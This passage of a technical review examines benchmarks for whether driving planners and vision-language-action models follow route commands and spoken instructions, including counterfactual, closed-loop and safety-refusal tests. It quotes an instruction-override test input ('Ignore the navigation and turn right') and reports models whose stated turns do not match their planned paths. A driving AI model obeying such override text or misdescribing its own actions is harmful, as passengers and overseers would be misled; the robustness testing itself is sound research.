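$$\text{NAVI}(T)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (x_N,y_N) \text{ lies on a lane of the commanded route,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The route includes parallel lanes that lead to the same destination, so NAVI does not penalise the choice between them. Wu and colleagues intend this because they want the car to follow the route sensibly rather than obey each command exactly.

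The definition is also lenient towards plans that stop before the junction. Suppose the example car is 22 metres from the junction and plans to brake to a halt at 4 m/s². It stops after about 15 metres, still in the approach lane. The left, straight and right routes all include that lane, so by this definition the plan complies with every command.

Among models trained on ordinary data, Hydra-MDP scores 69.6 on NAVI, TransFuser 67.5 and SSR 62.8. These averages include the original commands, so a planner that always reproduced the recorded route would score about 43 (1,512/3,531) without using the command.

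The original commands can be removed with some arithmetic. Suppose that NAVI is an average over samples and that Hydra-MDP obeyed every original command. It complied in 0.696 × 3,531 ≈ 2,458 samples. Taking away the 1,512 originals leaves 946 of 2,019 alternatives, so it obeyed

$$\frac{946}{2019}\approx 47\%$$

of them.

Averaging the score within each scenario first and then across scenarios would make little difference, giving about 45%, provided that compliance did not depend on the number of commands. Assuming that the models always follow the original commands is too generous. In *NaviHydra*, Hydra-MDP finished on the route in 97.7% of scenes over the whole NAVSIM test set, TransFuser in 96.9% and SSR in 90.7%. The last column of the table applies those rates to the original commands.

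| Planner | NAVI, all commands | Alternatives obeyed if it obeyed every original | Alternatives obeyed at its whole-test-set rate on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 | 47% | 49% |
| TransFuser | 67.5 | 43% | 45% |
| SSR | 62.8 | 35% | 42% |

Compliance with the original commands may be even lower at junctions, which would further raise the compliance estimates for substituted commands, so 47% is the low end for Hydra-MDP. Its overall failure rate of about 30% covers all commands, and its failure rate on substituted commands alone is probably close to 50%.

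### A combined measure and its floor

Wu and colleagues also combine direction and driving quality in a controllability measure. In *NaviHydra* they write it as

$$\text{CM}=\sum_{d}\sum_{c}\kappa(T_c^d)\,\text{PDM}(T_c^d),$$

where $T_c^d$ is the plan for scene $d$ under command $c$. The function $\kappa$ is 1 if the motion in the plan matches the command and 0 if it does not. The published values are on a scale of 0 to 100, so they appear to be averages over all scenes and commands.

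A planner that ignores its command produces one plan per scene, which can match only one of the three commands. Its CM can therefore be at most a third of its average PDM score. Dividing each planner's CM by its PDM score from the same test shows how far the planner exceeds that third.

| Planner in *NaviHydra* | PDM score | CM | CM as share of PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 32.7 | 22.6 | 69% |
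| TransFuser | 71.7 | 22.8 | 32% |
| Hydra-MDP | 88.0 | 28.3 | 32% |
| NaviHydra without the command | 87.8 | 22.5 | 26% |
| NaviHydra, complete | 91.4 | 36.2 | 40% |

The planner without a command scores 26% rather than 33%, presumably because some of its plans match none of the three commands. TransFuser and Hydra-MDP do only slightly better. SSR responds far more to the command, but its plans stay on the drivable area in only 46.2% of cases, compared with 98.8% for Hydra-MDP. SSR's CM is almost the same as TransFuser's, so CM alone cannot distinguish a planner that turns badly from one that barely turns.

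SSR is the most responsive of the three published planners on this measure but the least compliant on NAVI, probably because $\kappa$ measures the motion, while NAVI requires the plan to end on a particular lane. The earlier test also includes impossible commands, which SSR tends to follow. These differences may also explain why Hydra-MDP's plans seem to barely change with the command in one test but follow nearly half of the alternative commands in the other.

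### Commands that should wait or give way

Obeying a command immediately is sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues describe a car that has already begun a left turn when the command changes to "right". Switching to a right turn would take it towards a pedestrian. In another of their examples, the car is told to turn before it reaches the side road, and a policy that turns immediately leaves the road.

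*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), another preprint, shows the second kind of failure in SparseDrive, a published planner. The command "right" arrives too early, while a divider still separates the car from the turning, and SparseDrive follows the command into the divider. The preprint's own planner evaluates a set of reachable paths for safety and first takes the gentle left bend that the road requires. This is one chosen example, so it does not show how often either planner behaves this way.

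The way NAVSIM labels its commands may encourage premature turning. According to Dauner and colleagues, the command is "left" if the point 20 metres ahead on the route's centreline is more than 2 metres to the left. For a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the label changes only when the turn begins about 14 metres ahead. Any long left bend with a radius below about 100 metres is also labelled "left". A network trained on these data learns that "left" describes the next 20 metres. A passenger may say "left" 50 metres before the junction, so either the software that supplies the command has to delay it or the training data have to include earlier instructions.

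PlanContext tests whether a policy can tell such situations apart. Li and colleagues built 9,561 cases from 5,911 NAVSIM scenes, each with an original and an alternative command, and sorted them by what the policy should do.

| Situation under the alternative command | Correct response | Cases | Average success of 23 planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commanded route separates within 2 seconds | Follow | 334 | 10.01% |
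| The commanded route separates in 4.5 to 8 seconds | Wait | 251 | 62.91% |
| No road or adjacent lane in that direction | Reject | 5,285 | 73.28% |
| The car has already taken the original branch | Reject | 580 | 34.98% |
| A reachable lane lies alongside | Follow | 2,716 | 0.45% |
| The car is already moving sideways | Preserve the manoeuvre | 395 | 85.51% |

They left out separations between 2 and 4.5 seconds away, where either response could be reasonable. For the fourth row, the car must be at least 5 metres past the separation and have turned at least 10 degrees in about the last two seconds.

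A policy that ignores commands can do well on the "wait", "reject" and "preserve" cases as long as it drives competently. *NaviHydra* describes a test at a junction where the car could turn left or right but could not go straight. Given the command "straight", SSR followed it, while TransFuser and Hydra-MDP turned left. The left turn alone doesn't show that these two planners refused the command, because both also failed to respond to "right", a turn they could have made. A tester should credit a planner with refusing only if it also follows commands that can be carried out.

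### How PlanContext scores a plan

A case counts as a success only if the policy passes three checks, the first of which is on its decision. For an immediate turn, the plan must take the original route under the original command and the new route under the alternative command, and the change between the two plans must point towards the new route. For a command that should be delayed or overridden, the policy may slow down or stop, but the new command must not shift the planned path away from the road the car is on.

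For the second check, Li and colleagues draw a rectangle the size of the test vehicle, 5.18 by 2.30 metres, around each of the eight future positions. Every rectangle must lie entirely within the permitted area of road, with a tolerance of 0.35 metres. For an immediate turn, the permitted area is the commanded branch, so a car that continues down the original road fails even if it drives well. If that branch were a single lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred car would have 0.95 metres to spare on each side, including the tolerance, and a heading error of 10 degrees would use about 0.7 metres of it at the front corner.

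The third check covers collisions, the drivable area, wrong-way driving, traffic lights, time to collision and comfort. A plan has to pass all six.

Li and colleagues then combine the route-level results so that a planner cannot do well by always turning or never turning. The overall score is the geometric mean of the success rate on immediate turns and the average of the three success rates on waiting and rejecting. DynVLA, which makes none of the immediate turns and averages 64.54% on waiting and rejecting, scores zero. Lane changes and manoeuvres already under way have separate scores.

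### Results for 23 planners

All 23 planners were publicly available and used the command in some form. The table shows six of them. The last column is the average for waiting and rejecting.

| Planner | PDM score, full test set | Immediate turns made, of 334 | Success rate | Waiting and rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneVL | 88.92 | 75 | 22.46% | 68.79% |
| ChainFlow-VLA | 95.21 | 70 | 20.96% | 58.88% |
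| StateMLP | 65.52 | 52 | 15.57% | 8.68% |
| TransFuser | 83.39 | 46 | 13.77% | 52.98% |
| CLOVER | 94.48 | 2 | 0.60% | 57.35% |
| DynVLA | 87.20 | 0 | 0% | 64.54% |

OneVL, a VLA, makes the most immediate turns. ChainFlow-VLA succeeds in 70 cases and CLOVER in 2, although their PDM scores are almost equal. Model type does not explain the difference either, since some VLAs do as badly as CLOVER.

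*PlanContext* also reports results for two planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive's PDM score rose from 86.00 to 90.46 with this training, and its immediate turns fell from 71 to 62. DiffusionDrive's score rose from 88.05 to 90.95, and its immediate turns fell from 11 to 0. The PDM score has no term for obeying the command, so training towards such a score could reduce compliance, but two pairs of models are too few to establish that it does.

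Li and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.54 between driving quality and their route score, which suggests that better driving goes with worse compliance. They measured driving quality with a PDM score recomputed for the 5,911 PlanContext scenes under the original commands. Fifteen planners scored 7 to 12 points lower on these scenes than on the full test set. The other eight changed by less than one point, and they were the only planners that made fewer than 2% of the immediate turns.

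All the planners faced the same scenes, so harder scenes do not explain this split. For some planners, the two scores cannot come from the same run. *SUV* (2026), a preprint on one of the planners in the comparison, reports that the full test set has 12,146 scenes. DrivoR scored 93.96 on the full set and 83.56 on the 5,911 scenes, so it would need an average of 103.8 on the remainder, and the maximum is 100. Some setting must have differed between the runs, though the preprint does not discuss the discrepancy. With the full-set PDM scores from the same table, the rank correlation is −0.02. That supports the more modest conclusion that the PDM score does not indicate whether a planner obeys its route.

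### Why a planner without cameras does so well

StateMLP is a small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and command but no camera or lidar data. It makes 52 immediate turns, six more than TransFuser. It can do this because NAVSIM's command carries information about the next 20 metres of road. A network that has learned the typical path of a left turn at each speed will sometimes produce a path that fits the junction.

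StateMLP succeeds in only 8.68% of the waiting and rejecting cases, partly because it has no information about where the road goes. Its score on immediate turns is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and so are similar scores from other planners.

StateMLP also has the highest success rate on lane changes, at 8.73%, while no other planner reaches 0.34%. Like the others, it receives the car's motion as input, so motion input alone does not stop a network from using its command. This is consistent with the idea that the scene reduces the command's influence in planners with cameras, although StateMLP also differs from them in size and design.

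The lane-change results are hard to interpret as disobedience. Across all planners, the plans stayed within the permitted lanes in 97.57% of these cases and moved into the commanded lane in only 3.51%. But NAVSIM uses "left" for turns, sharp bends and some lane changes, and Li and colleagues found lane changes without a left or right label. They accept that this ambiguity may contribute to the low scores. Such labels do little to teach a network that "left" on a straight road means a lane change. Li and colleagues also could not always verify from the map that the lane change was legal.

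### Why TransFuser scores 67.5 on one test and 13.77 on the other

Part of the gap exists because the tests count success differently. TransFuser's 67.5 on NavControl includes the original commands. Without them, it succeeds on roughly 43 to 45% of the alternative commands. PlanContext counts a success only when the planner handles both the original and the alternative command correctly in the same scene.

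The rest comes mainly from how exact the path must be. For immediate turns, Li and colleagues break down the results of all 23 planners together:

| Requirement under the alternative command | Share of plans that meet it |
|---|---|
| Ends on the commanded route | 44.94% |
| Whole vehicle stays within the commanded branch | 19.49% |
| Passes the six safety checks | 66.12% |
| Meets all three requirements | 11.44% |
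| Also correct under the original command and in the change between plans | 10.01% |

Judged on direction alone, 44.94% of the planners' plans are correct, which is close to the estimate for TransFuser on NavControl. At most 43% of those plans (19.49/44.94) also keep the whole vehicle within the branch. These figures average very different planners and may not match TransFuser's own results, but there is independent evidence that TransFuser has this weakness. In *NaviHydra*, its plans stayed on the drivable area in 92.1% of ordinary test scenes and 84.6% of those in the controllability test. Wu and colleagues also show a scene in which TransFuser followed the commands but left the drivable area.

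The road check is hard to pass even when the car has already taken its branch and the policy only has to continue. In these cases, 88.12% of plans made the right decision, but only 46.87% kept the whole vehicle within the permitted area. Some failures on immediate turns therefore reflect generally imprecise cornering at junctions. To find out whether a policy uses its command, a developer should look at direction first. The 13.77% figure is the rate at which TransFuser uses the command and also drives the turn cleanly.

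The scenes also differ. PlanContext, for instance, excludes branches with ambiguous headings and cars that are nearly stationary, so the results would have differed even with the same scoring.

Some of the commanded turns may also be too close for the car to slow down in time. Li and colleagues divided the immediate turns into thirds by how soon the routes separated. Average success was 15.59% in the third with the most time, 11.28% in the middle third and 3.22% in the third with the least. Impossible turns may partly explain the lowest rate, but they cannot explain most of the failures, since success was below 16% even when the car had the most time.

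Success was also about 10 percentage points lower when at least two other road users occupied the commanded side than when none did. The replayed vehicles do not make room for a car on a new route. Li and colleagues present these differences as associations, and busy junctions may be harder for other reasons.

### Sample size and uncertainty

If the cases are independent, OneVL's 75 successes in 334 cases give a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 27%. CLOVER's 2 successes give an interval of about 0.2 to 2.2%, so OneVL clearly succeeds more often. TransFuser's interval, about 10 to 18%, overlaps heavily with StateMLP's, about 12 to 20%. Both planners faced the same scenes, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but StateMLP's lead of six cases would be convincing only if the two disagreed on hardly any others. The evidence shows no clear advantage for TransFuser's cameras and lidar on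 these turns, but it also doesn't show that StateMLP is better.

Li and colleagues estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing scenes at random with replacement and recalculating the scores 10,000 times. On the route score, 193 of 253 pairwise comparisons between planners remain significant after correction for multiple testing. OneVL leads ChainFlow-VLA by 4.17 points, with an interval of 0.74 to 7.43. The interval for each pair of adjacent planners from second to seventh place includes zero, so their order could easily change with a different set of scenes.

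Bootstrapping can't estimate uncertainty when a planner has no successes. Three planners made none of the 334 immediate turns, and their published interval for the route score runs from 0 to 0 because resampling failures produces only failures. If the cases are independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.9% would still be compatible with that result.

Repeating the evaluation does not measure this uncertainty. In *SUV*, six runs of the same trained network with the same random seed all gave a PDM score of 90.84. The scores of individual scenes had a standard deviation of 17.84, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points over 12,146 scenes. A yes-or-no test on 334 scenes has a margin of about 4.5 points at OneVL's success rate. Neither margin includes the variation from retraining the network with another seed.

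The true margins are probably wider because the cases are not fully independent. In the first version of NavControl, each scenario contributed about 16 samples, and NAVSIM records two frames a second, so many samples must show nearly the same approach to the same junction. If, for example, PlanContext's 334 immediate turns came from 100 approaches and results within an approach had a correlation of 0.5, the turns would be equivalent to about 154 independent cases, and OneVL's interval would widen to roughly 17 to 30%. A developer can avoid the problem by resampling whole approaches instead of single frames. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 independent cases, and measuring it to within 3 points takes about 1,070.

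Errors in the automatic scoring are another source of uncertainty. Three reviewers checked 500 randomly chosen cases, including the plans from all 23 planners. They disagreed with the category of 3 cases and with about 80 (0.7%) of the 11,500 verdicts on plans. That is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole, but immediate turns make up only 3.5% of it, so the sample would contain about 17 of them. If many of the disagreements fell on those cases, the error rate for immediate turns would be much higher.

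### From single plans to whole drives

NavControl and PlanContext each evaluate a single four-second plan from a recorded starting point. In closed loop, a policy replans many times on the way to a junction. It might ignore "left" two seconds before the turn and respond one second later, or begin to turn and then revert. A compliance rate of 47% on single plans therefore does not mean the car would miss 53% of its turns.

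The starting point is also artificial, because when the tester changes the command from "left" to "straight", the car may already be slowing and moving over for the left turn. A passenger who changes their mind at the last moment creates the same conflict, but on most journeys the command is set long before the junction, and the car's motion results from plans made under that command. A policy could therefore do better on the road than in the test. It could also do worse if it fails to slow early on and its speed then becomes a cue to go straight. Finding out which happens requires a closed-loop test that drives the same approach once under each command, with traffic that reacts.

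## Testing models that take spoken or written directions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a network trained on images and text so that it outputs a driving path. Its route input can be a sentence, which lets a passenger ask for things that "left", "straight" and "right" can't express, such as a particular parking space. Sentence input also adds new ways to miss the route. A VLA may respond to "turn left" but not to "take a left", turn too early, or choose the wrong vehicle when the passenger says "after the white van".

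Martinez-Sanchez and Greer compared a passenger's directions with those of Google Maps. They recorded 28 drives in which the passenger guided the driver while the app ran with its sound off, and found 87 manoeuvres that both gave directions for.

| The instructions included | Passenger | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| A road name | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| A distance | 0% | 34.5% |
| "Here", "now" or similar | 43.7% | 1.1% |
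| A fixed object | 52.9% | 67.8% |

The meaning of a phrase such as "right here" depends on when the passenger says it and what is in view then. The passenger's first instruction came a median of 22.8 seconds before the manoeuvre was complete, and the app's came 24.7 seconds before. The VLAs tested plan only 3 to 6.4 seconds ahead, so a model often has to drive for some time before an instruction should affect its plan. All the directions came from one passenger in one city, and other people may speak differently.

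Many VLAs also receive a driving command or target point from a route planner. If that input already indicates a left turn, a correct left turn doesn't show that the model used the language instruction. If the two inputs conflict, the model may follow the planner. The preprint *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the planner's input from its language tests. This isolates the effect of the instruction, but a model that relied on the planner during training may drive worse without it.

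### Alternative instructions at real junctions

For their main test, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded drives in which the manoeuvre at each junction was chosen at random from the legal options. A synthetic voice announced each manoeuvre once the car had cleared the previous junction. The drives included 321 approaches to 117 junctions. At 145 of the approaches the car could legally go left, right or straight on, and at the others it had two options, which gives 466 alternatives to the instructions given. Because the routes were random, a model couldn't predict the manoeuvre from what drivers usually do at a junction, but it could still infer it from the car's recorded motion.

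They froze each recording when the car was 15, 5 and 0 metres from the stop line. At each point they gave the model every legal instruction in turn, and then no instruction, while the images and motion history stayed the same. A plan counted as a turn if its heading over the last half second differed from the starting direction by more than 30 degrees. Counterfactual accuracy is the share of alternative instructions that produce the requested manoeuvre:

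$$\text{Acc}_{\text{cf}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M_\theta(S_i,\ell_i;\epsilon_i)=m(\ell_i)\big].$$

Here $S_i$ is the frozen scene and motion, $\ell_i$ is an alternative instruction, $m(\ell_i)$ is the manoeuvre it asks for, and $M_\theta$ is the manoeuvre the model plans, with $\epsilon_i$ standing for any randomness in the model. The gain subtracts the accuracy that the model reaches without an instruction:

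$$\text{Gain}_{\text{cf}}=100\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{cf}}-\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}).$$

$\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ is the accuracy of the plan made with no instruction, scored against the same requested manoeuvres. Subtracting it matters because a model that always drives straight on is right whenever the alternative is "straight". That would be about 32% of the alternatives if the drivers took each legal option equally often. Impromptu VLA, which its developers released without training it to follow instructions, has an accuracy of 29% at 15 metres and a gain of zero.

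The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the gain in brackets. The fine-tuned versions had further training on 54 drives guided by Google Maps.

| Model | 15 m | 5 m | 0 m | 0 m, parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 (+2) | 27 (+2) | 23 (+1) | 27 (0) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, fine-tuned | 24 (+4) | 13 (+3) | 1 (0) | 19 (0) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 (+8) | 10 (+2) | 2 (0) | 15 (−1) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55 (+31) | 25 (+18) | 4 (+3) | 34 (+15) |
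| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43 (+19) | 34 (+21) | – | – |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command | 78 (+54) | 89 (+77) | 93 (+86) | 21 (+15) |
| Qwen-Drive, fine-tuned | 42 (+17) | 35 (+22) | 45 (+42) | 59 (+33) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29 (0) | 27 (0) | 29 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Impromptu VLA, fine-tuned | 29 (0) | 14 (−1) | 7 (+4) | 0 (0) |

The preprint gives the same figures at 0 metres for Qwen-Drive with and without the command. Its text attributes the 93% to the version with the command, so the table above shows those figures only in that row.

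At 15 metres, adding a command raised Qwen-Drive's accuracy from 43% to 78%. The model could evidently plan most of the alternative manoeuvres, so when it was given only the sentence, it failed largely because it did not turn the words into a route.

### What the distance and the parked car imply

Subtracting the gain from the accuracy gives how often each model's plan matches an alternative without an instruction. For the fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super, this rate is 24% at 15 metres, 7% at 5 metres and 1% at the stop line. Because the alternatives exclude what the driver did, the fall suggests that the model increasingly plans the recorded manoeuvre as the car's speed, position and angle reveal it.

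The same thing happens to Qwen-Drive, whose figures without an instruction fall from 24% to 12% and then 7%. But its gain from an instruction rises from 54 to 86 points as the car nears the junction, while Alpamayo's drops from 31 to 3. Both models can infer the driver's choice from the recording, and this inference overrides the instruction in Alpamayo but usually not in Qwen-Drive. Compliance should also be easier to detect closer to the junction, because more of the turn falls within the planned path.

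High accuracy at the stop line doesn't necessarily mean good driving, though, because the test checks only the direction of the plan. If the recorded driver went straight through at 40 km/h, a left turn with a 10-metre radius would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide, but the test would still count it as a success.

In the parked condition, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer made the car appear stationary at the stop line by replacing the earlier images with copies of the current one and setting the motion history to zero. The fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super then obeyed 34% of alternative instructions instead of 4%, and the average heading difference between its "left" and "right" plans grew from 7 to 40 degrees. Its accuracy without an instruction also rose, from 1% to 19%. So 18 points of the 30-point improvement came from the model no longer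 favouring the recorded manoeuvre, and 12 came from a stronger response to the instruction.

This supports the view that apparent motion was overriding the instruction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ego state, because repeating the image also removes visual evidence of movement. Motion probably wasn't the only obstacle, since the 15-point gain is only half the gain at 15 metres from the line.

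Qwen-Drive with a command moved the other way, falling from 93% to 21% in the parked condition. One possible reason is the inertia problem, since a car that doesn't move can't reach the heading that counts as a turn. Tests with a parked car can therefore hide a model's compliance as well as reveal it, so testers should report how many plans keep the car stationary.

### Better predictions without more obedience

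Fine-tuning improved the models by the usual measure. On the passenger drives, the average distance between planned and recorded positions over three seconds fell by 23 to 59%. Alpamayo 1.5 improved most, from 1.89 to 0.78 metres. Before fine-tuning, it predicted 30% of left turns and 6% of right turns correctly. Afterwards, it predicted 83% of both.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer then removed the passenger's instruction at the same 5,012 moments. The errors of both fine-tuned Alpamayo models changed by less than a centimetre, within the margin of uncertainty. Their improvement from fine-tuning must therefore have come mainly from something other than the instruction, perhaps from adapting to the camera and the local roads. The instruction lowered the error of the fine-tuned Qwen-Drive by 5.2 centimetres and that of Impromptu VLA by 2.5 centimetres. Both reductions are small but distinguishable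 from zero.

These effects don't predict the results at the junctions. The fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super gained nothing from the passenger's instructions, yet it had a counterfactual gain of 31 points at 15 metres. Impromptu VLA benefited slightly from the instructions, but its counterfactual gain was 0 at 15 metres and −1 at 5 metres. On the passenger drives, the instruction usually agrees with the car's motion, so removing the instruction has little effect. Many of the moments also come more than three seconds before the turn. An instruction may change the speed or shape of Impromptu VLA's plan without producing a 30-degree turn before the plan ends.

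### Driving the same scene under two instructions

A frozen recording can't show whether a model would eventually make the turn. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, has the model drive each scene twice in closed loop. Both runs start with the same map, traffic, history and random seed, and only the instruction differs. The two instructions are mutually exclusive, such as turning left and going straight on. Both are feasible, since an automated driver with full information completed both tasks in every scene under three random seeds.

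Each instruction has a criterion that software can check. For a left turn, the car must take the left-hand exit. To park in space B204, it must be entirely inside the space, point the right way and stay nearly still for a set time. If the instruction sets a speed for a stretch of road, the car must drive the whole stretch at that speed, so a car that stops before the stretch fails. To pass, a run must also stay within safety and time limits, and it must not meet the criterion for the other instruction.

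If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are 1 for success and 0 for failure in the two runs, the single and paired success rates are

$$\text{SISR}=100\left\langle\frac{s_0+s_1}{2}\right\rangle,\qquad \text{CFPS}=100\,\langle s_0s_1\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over scenes and wordings. A policy that always turns left scores 50 on the first measure and 0 on the second in a left-or-straight test. One that ignores the instruction but picks a direction at random in each run can reach 25 on the second, because it will sometimes pick correctly twice. Fixing the seed prevents this only if the model really draws the same random numbers in both runs.

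The CARLA part has 64 pairs of instructions, each in three wordings, on maps that include an underground car park, a port and a campus. Another 30 pairs use simulations reconstructed from recordings of real roads.

| Model | CARLA, single success | CARLA, both succeed | Real roads, single success | Real roads, both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 11.67% | 0% |
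| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 6.67% | 3.33% |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | – | – | 13.33% | 0% |

You et al. emphasise that 93.2% of the successful CARLA runs had no successful counterpart. But the six main models succeeded in only about 118 of 2,304 runs, so two successes in one pair would be rarer still. If Alpamayo 1.5's 31 successes had fallen at random, both runs would have succeeded in about one of its 192 pairs, and both did in two. LMDrive completed 14 of the 128 tasks under all three wordings and never succeeded in both runs of a pair, but chance would have produced fewer than one such pair. The CARLA results therefore show that these models seldom complete what the instruction asks, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the models ignore it. Unfamiliar surroundings may partly explain the low success rate, since Alpamayo 1.5 and Qwen-Drive learned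 from real roads and not from a simulator.

The same preprint also reports a more direct, open-loop comparison, which doesn't depend on whether a model can finish a task. It used 441 pairs of instructions for recorded scenes from a Waymo dataset. The reference paths for the two instructions in a pair were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the four models' plans differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, less than a tenth as much as they should have.

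Alpamayo 1.5's results also show that a driving score can miss a failure to follow instructions. On the reconstructed roads it never collided or left the road, and it scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress. In one scene it scored 100 both when told to keep its lane and when told to move left, although it never changed lane. The score counts progress as long as the car stays within 5 metres of the reference path. The centre of the next lane is usually about 3.5 metres away, so a car can fail to make an instructed lane change and still score 100.

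The few successes varied with the wording of the directions. SimLingo completed 15 CARLA tasks under at least one wording but only 6 of them under all three. The tests used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Paraphrased, vague and contradictory directions

*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) studies only the effect of wording. The researchers replayed CARLA routes with the same traffic and random seed but rewrote the instructions in four ways, with eight versions of each. The table shows the change in driving score. With the original instructions, LMDrive scored 70.4 on the short routes and 35.6 on the full set, and BEVDriver scored 70.2 and 48.9.

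| Rewriting | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −14.9 | −9.0 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | −14.4 | −0.5 | +9.4 | −6.1 |
| Vague ("Make a turn up ahead") | −15.2 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −17.7 |
| Contradictory ("Ignore the navigation and turn right") | −33.6 | −32.5 | −4.4 | −14.3 |

Paraphrases and typing errors keep the meaning, so ideally they would not change a model's score. LMDrive's gain of 9.4 points from typing errors is hard to trust, because when Hamid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the errors instead of using templates, LMDrive lost 5.0 points on the same routes. The result clearly depends on the particular rewrites, and repeated runs with the original wording would show how much of it is due to chance.

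A lower score means something different in the last two rows, because the new text replaces the original instruction. "Make a turn up ahead" doesn't specify a direction, so even a perfect model could take the wrong road at many junctions. If the new instruction is to ignore the navigation and turn right, a model that follows it will leave the scored route and lose points. A model that takes the most likely road regardless of the text may lose fewer. Hamid and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness because the instruction overrides the intended route, but the drop is also evidence that the text has some control over the car.

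Infraction scores can be misleading too, because a car that drives less has fewer opportunities to break the rules. With vague instructions on the full routes, BEVDriver's infraction score improved from 0.82 to 0.95, but the model completed only 32% of the distance instead of 60%.

### Scoring obedience and refusal separately

Xie and colleagues designed their benchmarks to test separately whether a model follows harmless instructions and whether it avoids following dangerous ones. Otherwise, a model that ignores every instruction could look safe if tested only on dangerous instructions, and one that obeys everything could look good if tested only on harmless ones.

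CARLA-F measures how well a model follows instructions on 210 routes with no traffic and only green lights, so the model has no reason to refuse. Each route has a chain of instructions. A turn counts if the car ends within 15 metres of the correct endpoint, and a lane change counts if the car settles in the correct lane. After one failure, the remaining manoeuvres on that route also count as failures. B2D-C measures how the model responds to danger on 150 routes from Bench2Drive. It times an unsafe instruction to coincide with a hazard, for example telling the car to speed up to 15 m/s while a pedestrian is crossing.

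| Model | Instructions followed, CARLA-F | Routes completed safely, B2D-C | Collisions, B2D-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.4% | 36.7% | 66 |
| SimLingo, instruction-following mode | 55.6% | 12.7% | 166 |
| SimLingo, safety mode | 55.6% | 38.0% | 60 |
| Xie and colleagues' base model | 55.1% | 45.3% | 46 |
| Base model with a compliance decision | 59.8% | 70.5% | 40 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 67.3% | 38 |

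SimLingo's instruction-following mode increased obedience by 3.2 points and collisions by 100. Training the base model on five times as much data had the opposite effect. Its driving score under unsafe instructions rose from 70.6 to 79.2, but the share of safe instructions it followed fell from 65.3% to 55.1%, a decline that a test with only unsafe instructions would have missed.

SimLingo's compliance also depended heavily on whether the test was closed-loop and on the form of the input. The model, which learned partly from invented instructions, had succeeded in 83% of lane changes in its developers' open-loop test. In closed-loop driving on CARLA-F, it completed none of the lane changes requested in a sentence. When it was given a driving command instead of a sentence, its overall compliance was 73.6%, and its compliance for going straight on rose from 45.9% to 84.7%.

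SafeDriveVLA adds two things to the base model. The first is an explicit compliance decision, made before the model plans a path. The model outputs one of three labels: follow the instruction at once, follow it cautiously, or override it. Xie and colleagues derive the training labels from the expert's motion over the next 2.5 seconds. When the instruction is to follow the road, a stopped car that stays stopped gets the "override" label, whether the expert is refusing something dangerous or waiting at a red light. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not capture the driver's intent.

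The other addition is a prediction of what would happen if the car obeyed. The system matches words in the sentence to one of six manoeuvres and looks up the average path for that manoeuvre. A separate network then predicts how the camera view would change along that path, and the driving model receives the prediction as an extra input. This raised compliance from 59.8% to 83.0%, and compliance with instructions to move right one lane from 24.1% to 72.4%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to the prediction showing when it is safe to obey. But matching the words to a manoeuvre also gives the model something close to a driving command. Qwen-Drive's results show that a command alone can help a great deal, so a fair comparison would include a model given the matched command without the prediction. The test sentences come from fixed sets of paraphrases, so the matching may also fail on freer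 language.

The compliance figures leave out speed instructions, which SafeDriveVLA follows less closely than SimLingo. SafeDriveVLA missed the requested speed by an average of 4.28 m/s (about 15 km/h), compared with 1.44 m/s for SimLingo. The stored paths contain no information about the requested speed.

A third test, NavSim-C, applies the same idea to recorded scenes. Xie and colleagues chose 300 scenes and replaced each command with a turn that would cause a collision or take the car off its proper side of the road. AutoVLA's PDM score fell from 88.2 to 70.7, while CuriousVLA's fell from 90.6 to 84.4. Xie and colleagues conclude that CuriousVLA has the strongest awareness of conflict among the four models tested. They may be right, but a model whose driving depends little on commands would also have a small drop, and the following test didn't include CuriousVLA.

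A model can also avoid danger without responding correctly to a bad instruction. You et al. included six cases that called for refusing, falling back on a safe action or carrying out a limited version of the request. LMDrive stayed safe in five of the six but gave the required response in only two. Across six models, none of the 24 runs that called for a fallback or a limited version succeeded.

### When the stated turn and the planned path differ

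Some VLAs write a short explanation before they plan, such as that the car will move left to pass a stopped truck. A tester might take a statement like "turning left as instructed" as a sign of compliance. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether such statements match the planned paths. They selected scenes in which the explanation committed the car to the left or the right, then recorded which side the planned path ended on.

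| Model and data | Path ends on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |
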